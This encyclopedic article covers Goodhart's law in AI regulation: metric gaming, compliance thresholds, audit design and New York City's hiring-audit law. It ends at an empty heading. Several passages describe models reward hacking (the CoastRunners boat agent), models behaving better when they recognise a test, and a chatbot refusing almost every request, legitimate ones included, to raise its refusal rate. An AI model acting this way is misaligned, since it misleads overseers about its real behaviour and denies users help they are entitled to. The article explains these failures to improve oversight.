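# Goodhart's Law in AI Compliance: Detecting Gamed Metrics and Revising Them

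## What compliance metrics are and why targets distort them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it stood for once rewards or punishments depend on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975, half in jest. The law matters for the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) because nobody can tell just by looking whether an AI system is safe or fair. Laws, auditors and companies therefore rely on numbers that stand in for safety and fairness, and a great deal of money can depend on those numbers.

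A compliance metric is a number used to decide whether an AI system or its maker meets a requirement. One example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar threshold. Another example is the impact ratio, a fairness measure that divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer's screening software passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. A rule might require at least 0.8. A third example is the refusal rate in a safety test. An examiner might send a chatbot 500 dangerous requests and pass it if it refuses at least 95% of them.

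The purpose of the safety test, meaning the outcome the requirement exists to secure, is that the chatbot does not help people do serious harm. The refusal rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the purpose, and the threshold is 95%. The verification criterion is the whole stated procedure for checking: which requests are used, which version of the model is tested, who reads the answers, what counts as a refusal, and the pass mark. Two companies can face the same 95% threshold but take very different tests because the rest of the procedure differs. One proxy can also have several thresholds. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI, recounts that the 2023 order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since its drafters thought a given amount of computing was more worrying there.

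### From a footnote to a proverb

In the early 1970s, many central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money in the economy. It had moved in step with incomes and prices, and they hoped that restraining it would curb inflation. In 1970 the Bank of England, where Goodhart was an adviser, published an estimate of how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, and the Bank used that work as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending. Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Commercial banks, newly free to compete, offered much better interest on large deposits, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back.

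Goodhart noticed that the equation for the Bank's preferred broad measure of money had failed, while the one for the narrow measure, M1, still held. In other countries too, the worst breakdown almost always came in the measure the central bank had chosen. Goodhart summarized this in a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney, writing that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". An encyclopedia entry in Goodhart's own voice, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), describes the line as a throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The oil shock and a property boom in the same years would also have strained any such equation.

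The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, independently arrived at a similar law. According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), he did so before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's remark covers only the corruption of the indicator. One of Campbell's cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors earned more as pupils' test scores rose. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. They argued that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

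The wording most people know came two decades later, and it isn't Goodhart's. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern refined this in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), writing about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than Goodhart's. His phrase "will tend to collapse" allows for a measure that gets worse but is still worth having, and the difference matters to anyone who runs a compliance regime.

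### Four ways for a metric to come loose

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this distortion, which the proverb itself does not explain. In the paper's basic setting, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and approves whatever scores above a cut-off. The AI examples below are illustrations, because the paper does not cover AI compliance.

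The regressional mechanism needs no opponent. A score is partly true quality and partly error, and whoever picks out high scores picks out lucky errors too. Suppose an examiner tests many AI systems for safety. Let their true quality Q follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the test's error N do the same, independently of Q. The score is M = Q + N. Its variance is 2, and quality supplies half of that, so the best estimate of quality from a score m is

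E[Q | M = m] = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(N)) × m = m/2.

A system that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and the rest of its score is, on average, luck. A more accurate test narrows the gap between score and expected quality (with an error variance of ¼, the expected quality would be 2.4), but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the effect occurs with any inexact metric. The effect is fairly benign because a higher score still means higher expected quality, and an examiner who knows how noisy the test is can correct for it.

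Regression to the mean may explain some of what Goodhart saw. Central banks tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable record, and part of any such record is luck, so the chosen measure should have been expected to become somewhat less stable whatever the banks did. But this effect would only have brought the chosen measures back towards the others, so it does not explain why they did worst.

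Extremal failure happens when a strong push on a metric takes it beyond the range where it was observed to move with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is too strong for the instrument. A higher refusal rate in a chatbot may well go with better judgement while rates are moderate, but the easiest way to reach a 99.9% refusal rate is to refuse nearly everything, including a nurse's question about what dose of a painkiller is fatal.

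In the causal case, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal, even if nobody cheats. Suppose that AI companies with long safety reports have had fewer accidents because a well-staffed safety team both writes more and catches more faults. A regulator who requires long reports will get them, but the requirement doesn't change the staffing that prevented accidents. If the regulator instead requires every company to hire a large safety team, accidents may fall, but regulators can then learn very little from report length because staffing no longer differs between companies.

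Adversarial failure, finally, involves another agent with its own goals. The familiar form is the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant write the incentive as an addition. Before the reward, the agent pursues its old goal; afterwards it pursues its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The regulator's goal is not part of the sum. A developer who trains a model on the safety test's own questions is pursuing the metric for the developer's own ends, much as the Texarkana contractors did.

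The paper also models a subtler version that works without any reward. The regulator's metric is G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is something irrelevant to it. An agent who knows this selects its candidates by H × X, where H is the agent's own goal. When the regulator then picks high scorers, it tends to pick candidates with high X, and among the agent's candidates those also have high H. For example, a company might submit for approval only those versions of a model in which a reassuring tone, which the graders happen to like, goes with low running costs. When the regulator picks the versions with the best scores, it gets the ones that are cheap to run.

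### When some companies pad their scores

The examiner's estimate of quality changes when companies work to raise their scores. Suppose half of the companies put in effort that adds 2 to the metric and nothing to quality. A company that scores 3 this way would otherwise have scored 1, so its expected quality is 0.5. The examiner cannot see which companies padded their scores, but scores around 3 are about seven times as common among those that did, so roughly 88% of the systems at that score are padded. The expected quality of a system scoring 3 therefore falls from 1.5 to about 0.62. With a pass mark of 3, the results are as follows.

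| Who adds 2 points | Expected quality at a score of exactly 3 | Share of systems that pass | Average quality of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.50 | 1.7% | 1.75 |
| Half of the companies | 0.62 | 13% | 0.97 |
| All companies | 0.50 | 24% | 0.92 |

Even in the bottom row, the systems that pass are better than the average system, whose quality is 0. The measure has become worse but not worthless, which fits Goodhart's wording better than Strathern's. The harm is clearer from an honest company's perspective. Honest companies can see that their system of quality 1.5 passes about 7% of the time, while a padder's system of quality 0.5 passes about 31%.

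Companies may also pad their scores by different amounts. If each adds just enough to reach 3, almost every system scores 3 and the score carries almost no information. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of performance targets in the English health service, describes a similar crowding towards the target. There, the crowding came from both sides, because units that had been doing better than the target also had reason to let their performance fall to it.

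### Rules whose proxies fail

Lawyers face the same problem when they draft rules. The Institute for Law and AI calls it governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy term or metric that fails to achieve the rule's purpose. The term draws on engineering vocabulary that distinguishes what a designer wants from an AI system (the ideal specification), what the designer writes down (the design specification) and how the finished system behaves (the revealed specification). In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in the video game CoastRunners, but rewarded it for points because points were easier to program. The agent learned to drive in tight circles, repeatedly collecting the same power-ups and crashing into other boats, and never finished the course. In law, the ideal specification corresponds to a statute's purpose, the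 design specification to its text, and the revealed specification to the text's effects as courts and agencies apply it.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* classifies the failures using two terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers conduct that is irrelevant to its purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct that is relevant. The standard example is H.L.A. Hart's imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant to keep diesel fumes away from visitors, it is over-inclusive because it excludes vehicles that emit none. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles.

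Some misfit between a rule and its purpose is worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. Misfit can also cause severe problems. A 2011 Nevada law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new models with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was too narrow. It banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit. The Nevada law shows that a rule can be misspecified without anyone gaming it, but an under-inclusive rule also leaves gaps that people can exploit.

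The American export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for today's compute thresholds. The government defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials raised the threshold from 195 in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and, after further increases, 85,000 in 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on the speed of a single machine could no longer control access to that much computing power. The metric still stayed in force until 2006. Similarly, more ordinary projects cross a fixed threshold on training compute as computing gets cheaper, and capable models can stay under it as training methods improve. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. The institute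 concludes that a compute threshold is likely, soon after it takes effect, to cover models it shouldn't and miss models it should cover.

The article's historical cases are all failures, and it makes no in-depth comparison with rules outside emerging technology. It is therefore good evidence of how proxies fail, but it only weakly supports estimates of how often they do. The remedies it proposes include explicit statements of purpose and faster revision.

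### What counts as gaming, and who can do it

Gaming means improving a measured result without serving the measure's purpose, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Bevan and Hood describe it as "hitting the target and missing the point", and they also include letting performance slip where no target applies. In one of their examples, British family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, so in many places patients could not book appointments further ahead.

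Banks can game a metric without breaking any rule. British banks had to hold a certain proportion of liquid assets, and officials expected to restrain lending by keeping such assets scarce. But some kinds of private borrowing counted as liquid assets. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) explains that banks could shift their interest rates so that customers borrowed through commercial bills, which counted, instead of ordinary advances, which did not. This would improve the ratio while lending continued.

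A metric can rise because of real improvement, honest error or gaming. Suppose the employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 reports 0.85 a year later. The software's maker may have removed a question about career breaks that held women back and did not predict job performance, which is real improvement. A clerk may have left a batch of rejected applicants out of the spreadsheet, which is honest error. Or the employer may now pass more women at the stage the audit counts and reject them at the next stage, which it does not count. All three changes can produce the same 0.85, but only the last is gaming. Bevan and Hood make a similar argument about health targets. When a target is reported as met, central controllers cannot tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured work has suffered, whether the target was met in a way that worked against its goal, or whether someone has doctored the figures.

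An obsolete proxy is different because the fault lies with the rule. When ordinary desktop machines outgrew the supercomputer limits of the 1990s, their makers were simply building better computers. But it can be hard to separate a faulty rule from gaming. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the modified versions there. A year later the Commerce Department banned those too. Nvidia could fairly reply that firms may sell what a published limit allows. The redesign was still gaming by the definition used here, because the new chips met the metric and remained useful for the AI training that the rule was meant to hinder. Gaming in this sense describes what happened to the measurement, not whether anyone deserves blame.

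Well-intentioned providers can also game metrics. Bevan and Hood sort service providers into four types: "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who neither advertise failures nor manipulate data; "reactive gamers", who broadly share the regulator's goals but will game given a reason and an opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who reject those goals and manipulate data to hide what they do. They worry that honest providers will learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and become reactive gamers, as the 7% and 31% in the padding example would suggest.

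In AI compliance, the developer has the most opportunities to game a metric, since it trains the model, chooses which version is tested and often reports the result. The organisation that uses the system, such as the employer above, decides how the software fits into a larger process and which cases are counted. An auditor may depend on the company it audits for next year's contract, and can choose the most lenient of several defensible methods. Bevan and Hood regard independent third parties as a possible check on cheating, but found that most such bodies in England had only limited independence. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry adds that officials who set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

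Unlike the others on this list, the model can game a metric without anyone intending it. The CoastRunners agent got a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which its designers had not wanted. Researchers now call this reward hacking. A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability known as test recognition or evaluation awareness. If it behaves better under test than in ordinary use, its score will be misleading even when the developer and the auditor are both honest.

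## Choosing a metric and finding its weak points before it binds

A regulator can find many of a metric's weak points before anyone has a reason to exploit them. Manheim uses the term "pre-gaming" for when a metric's designers imagine how they would cheat it and then repair it. For benchmarks, software can help by scanning for exploitable flaws. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, but there is still time to test metrics this way for high-risk AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for those systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

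### Six questions about a proposed metric

A proposed rule might allow a health-advice chatbot to go on sale only if fewer than 5% of its answers are dangerously wrong. The reviewer should ask who picks the sample of questions, who runs the test, what counts, when the test takes place, who knows the criteria, and what a pass is worth. For each of these, the reviewer looks for the easiest way to get below 5% without making the chatbot safer, then either changes the rule or records the weakness that remains.

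The choice of sample alone can decide the result. Suppose the chatbot is dangerously wrong on 1% of simple questions and 10% of questions about combining medicines. If users ask equal numbers of each, the true rate is 5.5% and the chatbot should fail. But if the company declares that 80% of questions will be simple, and the auditor samples accordingly, the expected rate is 2.8%. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes comparing the declared mix with real traffic later and charging the company for the difference. No finite charge makes perfect honesty the most profitable choice, because a small misstatement raises the chance of a pass in proportion to its size, while the charge grows with the square of its size. A larger charge still limits the damage, since quadrupling it halves the upper bound on the extra failures a company can hide.

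Sample size matters too, because auditors allow a margin for chance. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure to an auditor over 12 rounds. For a reported rate near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A company that overstates its result by 5 points would therefore be caught with 1,000 cases but would escape detection with 100. Requiring a minimum sample size prevents this, but it also flags honest companies that have few cases.

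*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may also sell services to the developers they test, so an auditor may depend on the developer for more than next year's contract. The rule should settle who pays the evaluator, whether payment depends on the result, and who grades the answers. deVadoss also suggests a sealed sample. The auditor picks real conversations at random in advance, locks the choice with a cryptographic commitment, and reveals it only afterwards. This prevents the chatbot from behaving better on the conversations that count and the auditor from swapping them after seeing the results, but it doesn't help if the company controls the grading.

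An overall rate can hide a group of users for whom the system fails badly. If the chatbot is dangerously wrong 30% of the time for the 5% of users who write in a minority language, and 2% of the time for everyone else, its overall rate is 3.4% and it passes. If a reliable check of the small group takes 200 cases, a random sample of all users needs about 4,000 cases to include them. The reviewer should also ask what happens when the chatbot is switched off. Under a rule that counts only the chatbot's errors, withdrawing it will always score better, even if patients then wait days for a nurse.

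A vaguely defined metric lets a company choose which figure to report. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a company that drew five estimates of the same quantity each round and reported the best one gained about 4.5 points on average. The rule should therefore fix the definition in advance. It should also fix the measurement date, because a company could otherwise report an old figure to hide a recent decline.

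Whether the company knew the audit dates made the largest difference. When it knew which four of the 12 rounds the auditor would check, it reported honestly in those and overstated its result in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. When the auditor published its method of drawing dates but kept the dates private, it caught the misreporting in all 30 runs, usually within the first few rounds. An auditor should also keep its own reference data private. The study shows which details of a rule deserve attention, but it doesn't estimate how often companies behave this way, and its simulated auditor always knew the true figure, which no real auditor does.

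Fixes to a metric can go too far. In Manheim's example, a school measures teachers' classroom hours, notices that lesson planning suffers, and responds by also requiring set amounts of planning. Teachers then lose the freedom to choose what helps their pupils most. A limit can also become a target, as when regulators capped flight crews' working hours and airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could, possibly leaving them more overworked than before.

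### When a reward draws effort away from other work

The value of a pass affects how people divide their time, even if nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced the problem with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker cares only about total effort, and for a fixed wage will willingly do a certain amount and divide it as the employer asks.

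Imagine a safety team that willingly works 100 hours a week on fixed pay. It can spend *m* hours preparing a model for a regulator's test, which the company can measure, and *u* hours investigating strange failures in real use, which the company can't measure. Let the value of the week's work be √(*m* × *u*), so that neither task is worth anything without the other. On fixed pay, the team splits its time equally and produces a value of 50. Suppose the company then adds a bonus for measured work. Investigation earns no bonus, so the team moves all its time to test preparation and also works longer. If it works 120 hours, measured work rises from 50 hours to 120, but the value falls from 50 to √(120 × 0) = 0. Even a tiny bonus would move all the hours to test preparation. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a setting like this the best contract has no bonus.

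The result is extreme because an hour on one task substitutes perfectly for an hour on the other. When a measured hour displaces less than an hour of unmeasured work, the best reward (ignoring measurement error) is the value of an extra measured hour minus the value of the work it displaces. If a measured hour is worth 3, an unmeasured hour is worth 5, and each measured hour displaces half an unmeasured one, the reward should be 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If each displaces 0.8 of an hour, the difference is 3 − 4 = −1, and any reward does harm. But if test preparation makes investigation easier, the reward should be higher than 3. A reviewer therefore needs to know what a company's staff will stop doing once the metric is rewarded.

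*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a similar problem in audits of AI harms that add noise to the data to protect individuals' privacy. In the model, a developer who wants to look good with little effort reduces the harms that the audit detects best, so the remaining harm is concentrated in areas where detection is weakest.

One remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is to give the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone on a fixed wage. An AI company could similarly separate its incident investigators from the team that prepares for tests. A regulator can rely on this only partly, because a fine falls on the whole company and its managers can still move money between the teams.

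### Secrecy, chance, variety and late decisions

Manheim discusses four features that make a metric harder to game. Each makes the metric less fair, less predictable for the companies that must comply, or more expensive.

Secrecy is the most direct defense against gaming, since companies cannot prepare for a measure they do not know. It works only if they still understand the goal; otherwise the results look arbitrary and don't motivate anyone. Secrecy also wears off, because companies infer the measure from who passes, and officials whose own performance depends on the results may reveal details. Manheim therefore thinks secret metrics work best when the examiner uses them once and then replaces them, as schools do with exam papers, but this means paying for new questions every time. Secrecy also undermines trust, and some laws require openness. A sensible compromise for AI rules is to publish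 the purpose, method and pass mark, and keep only the test items private.

With randomisation, companies know the possible measures but not which ones will count, or how much, so they gain less by preparing for any single measure. It can also keep audit costs down, because an auditor who checks a few sites at random need not check them all. However, two equally good companies may get different results by chance, and random weights match the regulator's priorities less well than chosen ones. Regulators could also make more use of randomisation to test metrics. If they assign different metrics to groups of companies by lot, they can compare the groups and learn which metric works best.

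Diversification means using several measures at once. A single metric in effect gives zero weight to anything it leaves out, so adding even a crude measure of the missing part can help. Measures that require different behaviour are also harder to game at the same time. However, using more measures means collecting more data and makes it less clear what to aim for. Manheim adds that a complicated set of measures makes it harder for its designers to see how someone might game it.

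The regulator can also leave part of the metric undecided until afterwards, for instance by dropping any measure that companies seem to have gamed. The threat alone discourages gaming, and each measure can stay simple. But this option is the hardest to defend as fair. A company that loses its licence under weights chosen after the fact has a reasonable complaint, and officials with that much discretion can favour their friends. Feedback also comes late. Manheim suggests limiting the late decision to part of the metric, giving it to someone without a stake in the result, or setting up a lottery in advance to make it.

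### A simulation of private tests

Keeping test items private can also change what a test measures. Dave, Truong and their colleagues, most of them at Stanford, simulated a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Each developer's model had some level of skill in each of six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score was a weighted sum of those levels plus some noise, and customers' satisfaction depended on the abilities they needed. Language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while a second version used fixed rules instead.

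When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on 10 of them. It widened on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning in all ten runs. In the version with fixed rules, the gap changed in the same direction for 12 of the 13.

The widening comes from an assumption that the private test weights abilities slightly differently from the public one. The clinical benchmark mostly measures knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to reasoning, in which the developers had invested more. For example, a model that scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge gets 0.605 overall if knowledge has a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35. With equal weights, the same model gets 0.65, although doctors who use it are no better off.

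This is weak evidence about how companies respond to secrecy. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change came from the different scoring weights, and hardly any from developers changing their plans. When private and public tests had identical weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. The results also depended on the choice of benchmarks. When the opening set included a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for others to test, and the counts of 10 and three are not forecasts for real leaderboards. The simulation does suggest an easy precaution. Before replacing a public test with a private one, an examiner can run the same models on both and check that the private test still tracks the ability it is named after.

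### Separate pass marks or a weighted average

A regulator with several metrics has to combine them. If a health chatbot scores 95 for general advice, 95 for privacy and 50 for recognising emergencies, it passes a rule that requires an average of 80 but fails one that requires 80 on each test. The second rule is safer for users who may be having an emergency, such as a heart attack. An average also encourages a company to work on whichever scores are easiest to raise, while separate minimums encourage it to work on the tests it is failing but don't reward it for exceeding the minimum.

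*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes separate thresholds for high-risk uses and would allow weighted averages only for low-risk administrative ones. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also pass. The proposal comes from a single author and is untested, but it follows aviation practice, where one critical fault is enough to ground an aircraft. However, requiring a system to pass every test makes it more likely that a sound one will be rejected. A sound system with an independent 5% chance of failing each of five tests through bad luck will fail at least one about 23% of the time.

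Separate marks also have a less obvious weakness. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can get every compliant provider to enter the market and every other provider to stay out. In its model, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which lets it earn an amount that depends on its test results, up to a cap. Providers know how good their systems are and enter only if they expect to earn more than the fee, so the regulator must design licences that are worth the fee to every compliant provider and no others.

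They prove that this is possible exactly when the non-compliant patterns of results form a credal set. The important condition is that any random mixture of non-compliant patterns must also be non-compliant, though the set must also include its own boundary. A mixture's expected earnings are an average of its parts' expected earnings, so if two bad models can each expect to earn no more than the fee, the same is true of any mixture of them. If the rule counts that mixture as compliant, the regulator cannot make entry worthwhile for it without also making entry worthwhile for at least one of the bad models.

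Checklists usually break this condition. Suppose the pass mark is 80 on each of two tasks, and one model scores 95 and 70 while another scores 70 and 95. Both models fail, but a provider that sends each question to one of them at random, with equal probability, will average 82.5 on both tasks and pass. A pass mark on a weighted average of the two scores prevents this, because a mixture's average is never higher than that of its better model. A regulator could instead treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, but would then reject some providers who meet the stated rule.

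This is a weak argument for the weighted average, the rule that lets the chatbot through despite its failures in emergencies. If users receive the random mixture, they get 82.5% accuracy on both tasks, which is what the rule required. The theorem also concerns perfect sorting, while an examiner with thousands of answers can estimate each score closely and will misjudge few systems except those near a pass mark. The set-up of entry fees and licences with capped earnings is also quite different from existing AI law. Separate marks remain the better choice for dangers that no strength elsewhere can make up for, and an examiner with enough access can test each model behind the service.

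### How likely detection must be

Even a well-built metric needs consequences for faking results. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model people or firms that can either improve honestly or fake a result. In the simplest version of the model, faking stops when the chance of being caught, multiplied by what the faker would lose, is at least as large as the gain from faking. That gain is normally the cost of honest improvement minus the cost of faking.

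If a company can save €2 million by gaming a test instead of fixing its model, and the fine is €15 million, the chance of detection *p* must satisfy

*p* × 15 > 2, so *p* > 2/15, or about 13.3%.

The €15 million in the example comes from Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is therefore the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of up to €500 million, not a typical one. Small changes to the example change the answer a lot.

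| Change to the example | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| A company that is caught also loses the €2 million gain | 11.8% |
| Only half of detected cases end in a fine | 26.7% |
| The usual fine is €5 million | 40% |
| The check also wrongly fines 5% of honest companies | 18.3% |
| Turnover is €2 billion and the fine is the full 3% | 3.3% |

The row on wrongful fines compares gaming with honest compliance. If honest companies also face a 5% chance of paying €15 million, gaming adds only *p* − 5% to the risk, and that difference must exceed 13.3% to deter gaming. There is also a practical concern in Brussels that gaming will be detected but not fined. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups told the Commission that the regime's credibility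 depended on using the penalties.

The calculation also leaves out sanctions other than fines. As Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. For a company with large European sales, that could cost far more than €15 million. Companies also act on their own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be far from the real one. A regulator can also reduce the €2 million. If it makes honest compliance €1 million cheaper, say by supplying good test tools, the necessary chance of detection falls to 6.7%.

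Finally, inspections cost money, and a regulator can check less often without weakening the expected penalty if it raises the fine. For a company that weighs only averages, a €150 million fine with a 1.33% chance of detection is as strong a deterrent as a fine one-tenth the size with ten times the chance of detection. But a company wrongly found guilty loses ten times as much under the larger fine. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an enforcer who does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checking. In their model, once a penalty is set, the best amount of checking is the least that stops the gaming.

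## Checking who has escaped measurement: hiring audits in New York City

Fines deter only the companies an inspector can find. A regulator therefore needs to know who should have reported a number before checking whether the reported numbers are honest, because even a perfect metric gives no information about those who never report. This can happen when an AI developer doesn't disclose a training run, and it happens with hiring software in New York City. Since July 2023, the city has let employers use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. About five months later, researchers looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, but nobody knows how many of the other 373 should have published one.

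### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify job applicants or employees up for promotion, but only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase in a 2023 rule. Software meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

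Employers apply this test to themselves. Suppose a company chooses whom to interview by giving a résumé-scoring tool 40% of the weight, and work experience and a written answer 30% each. It needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33% for the tool, 34% for experience and 33% for the written answer, it no longer needs one, although the tool still scores every applicant and the list of interviewees may hardly change. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, points out that two employers can therefore use identical models and have different legal duties. The company doesn't have to tell the city what weights it chose or why it considers itself exempt.

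Such a change is gaming if it is made only in the policy document and recruiters go on interviewing whoever scores highest. The employer then avoids the audit, and applicants are no better off. If recruiters do start to overrule the score, any bias in it does less harm to applicants, which is what the city wanted.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in its official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion. Software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply needs no audit, even though it can determine who hears about a vacancy.

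### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

The auditor calculates impact ratios separately by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If an employer selects 48 of 120 women and 90 of 180 men, the women's impact ratio is

(48/120) / (90/180) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss large differences among the top scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If men have nine of the ten highest scores, an employer that interviews the ten top scorers will see 9% of the men and 1% of the women, a ratio of 0.11.

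The employer must post a summary on its own website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the size, rate and ratio of each group, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These duties fall on the employer, not the software's vendor. The auditor must not have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the city does not approve auditors or keep a central collection of their reports.

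An accurate summary can still hide a poor result. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's software passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. If nine other employers each pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the pooled rates are 500/1,000 for men and 480/1,000 for women, and all ten employers can publish a ratio of 0.96.

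Auditors may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data from the ratios. In one of the city's own sample audits, the lowest of 14 ratios for combined groups is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 of 17. Excluding them raises the lowest ratio to 0.806. The exemption is sensible because one selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. Here, one more would have raised it to 0.90. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, but a reader who looks only at the ratios will miss the group's low result.

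### The four-fifths rule and the missing pass mark

The gap between 0.789 and 0.806 matters because it straddles the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidance on employment discrimination. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the comparison group's, the hiring method may be having a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages the group, intentionally or not. The 48 women selected in the example above are just enough to meet the threshold; with 47, the ratio would be 0.78. In a sample of that size, a gap at least as large as the one between 40% and 50% would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the rule is better for picking out cases to investigate than for deciding them.

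Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, whether 0.80 or any other figure, and the department's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds. In another of the city's sample audits, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under this law, an employer could publish that result and keep using the tool. By contrast, an Illinois amendment in force since January 2026 forbids the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

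New York employers must also obey other discrimination laws, which gives them a reason not to publish their audit results. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that the state amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 to recognise disparate impact expressly, although President Trump had told federal agencies in April to give such cases low priority. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 complies with the city's law, but anyone who sues under the state's law can use that ratio as evidence.

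### What 18 reports from 391 employers can show

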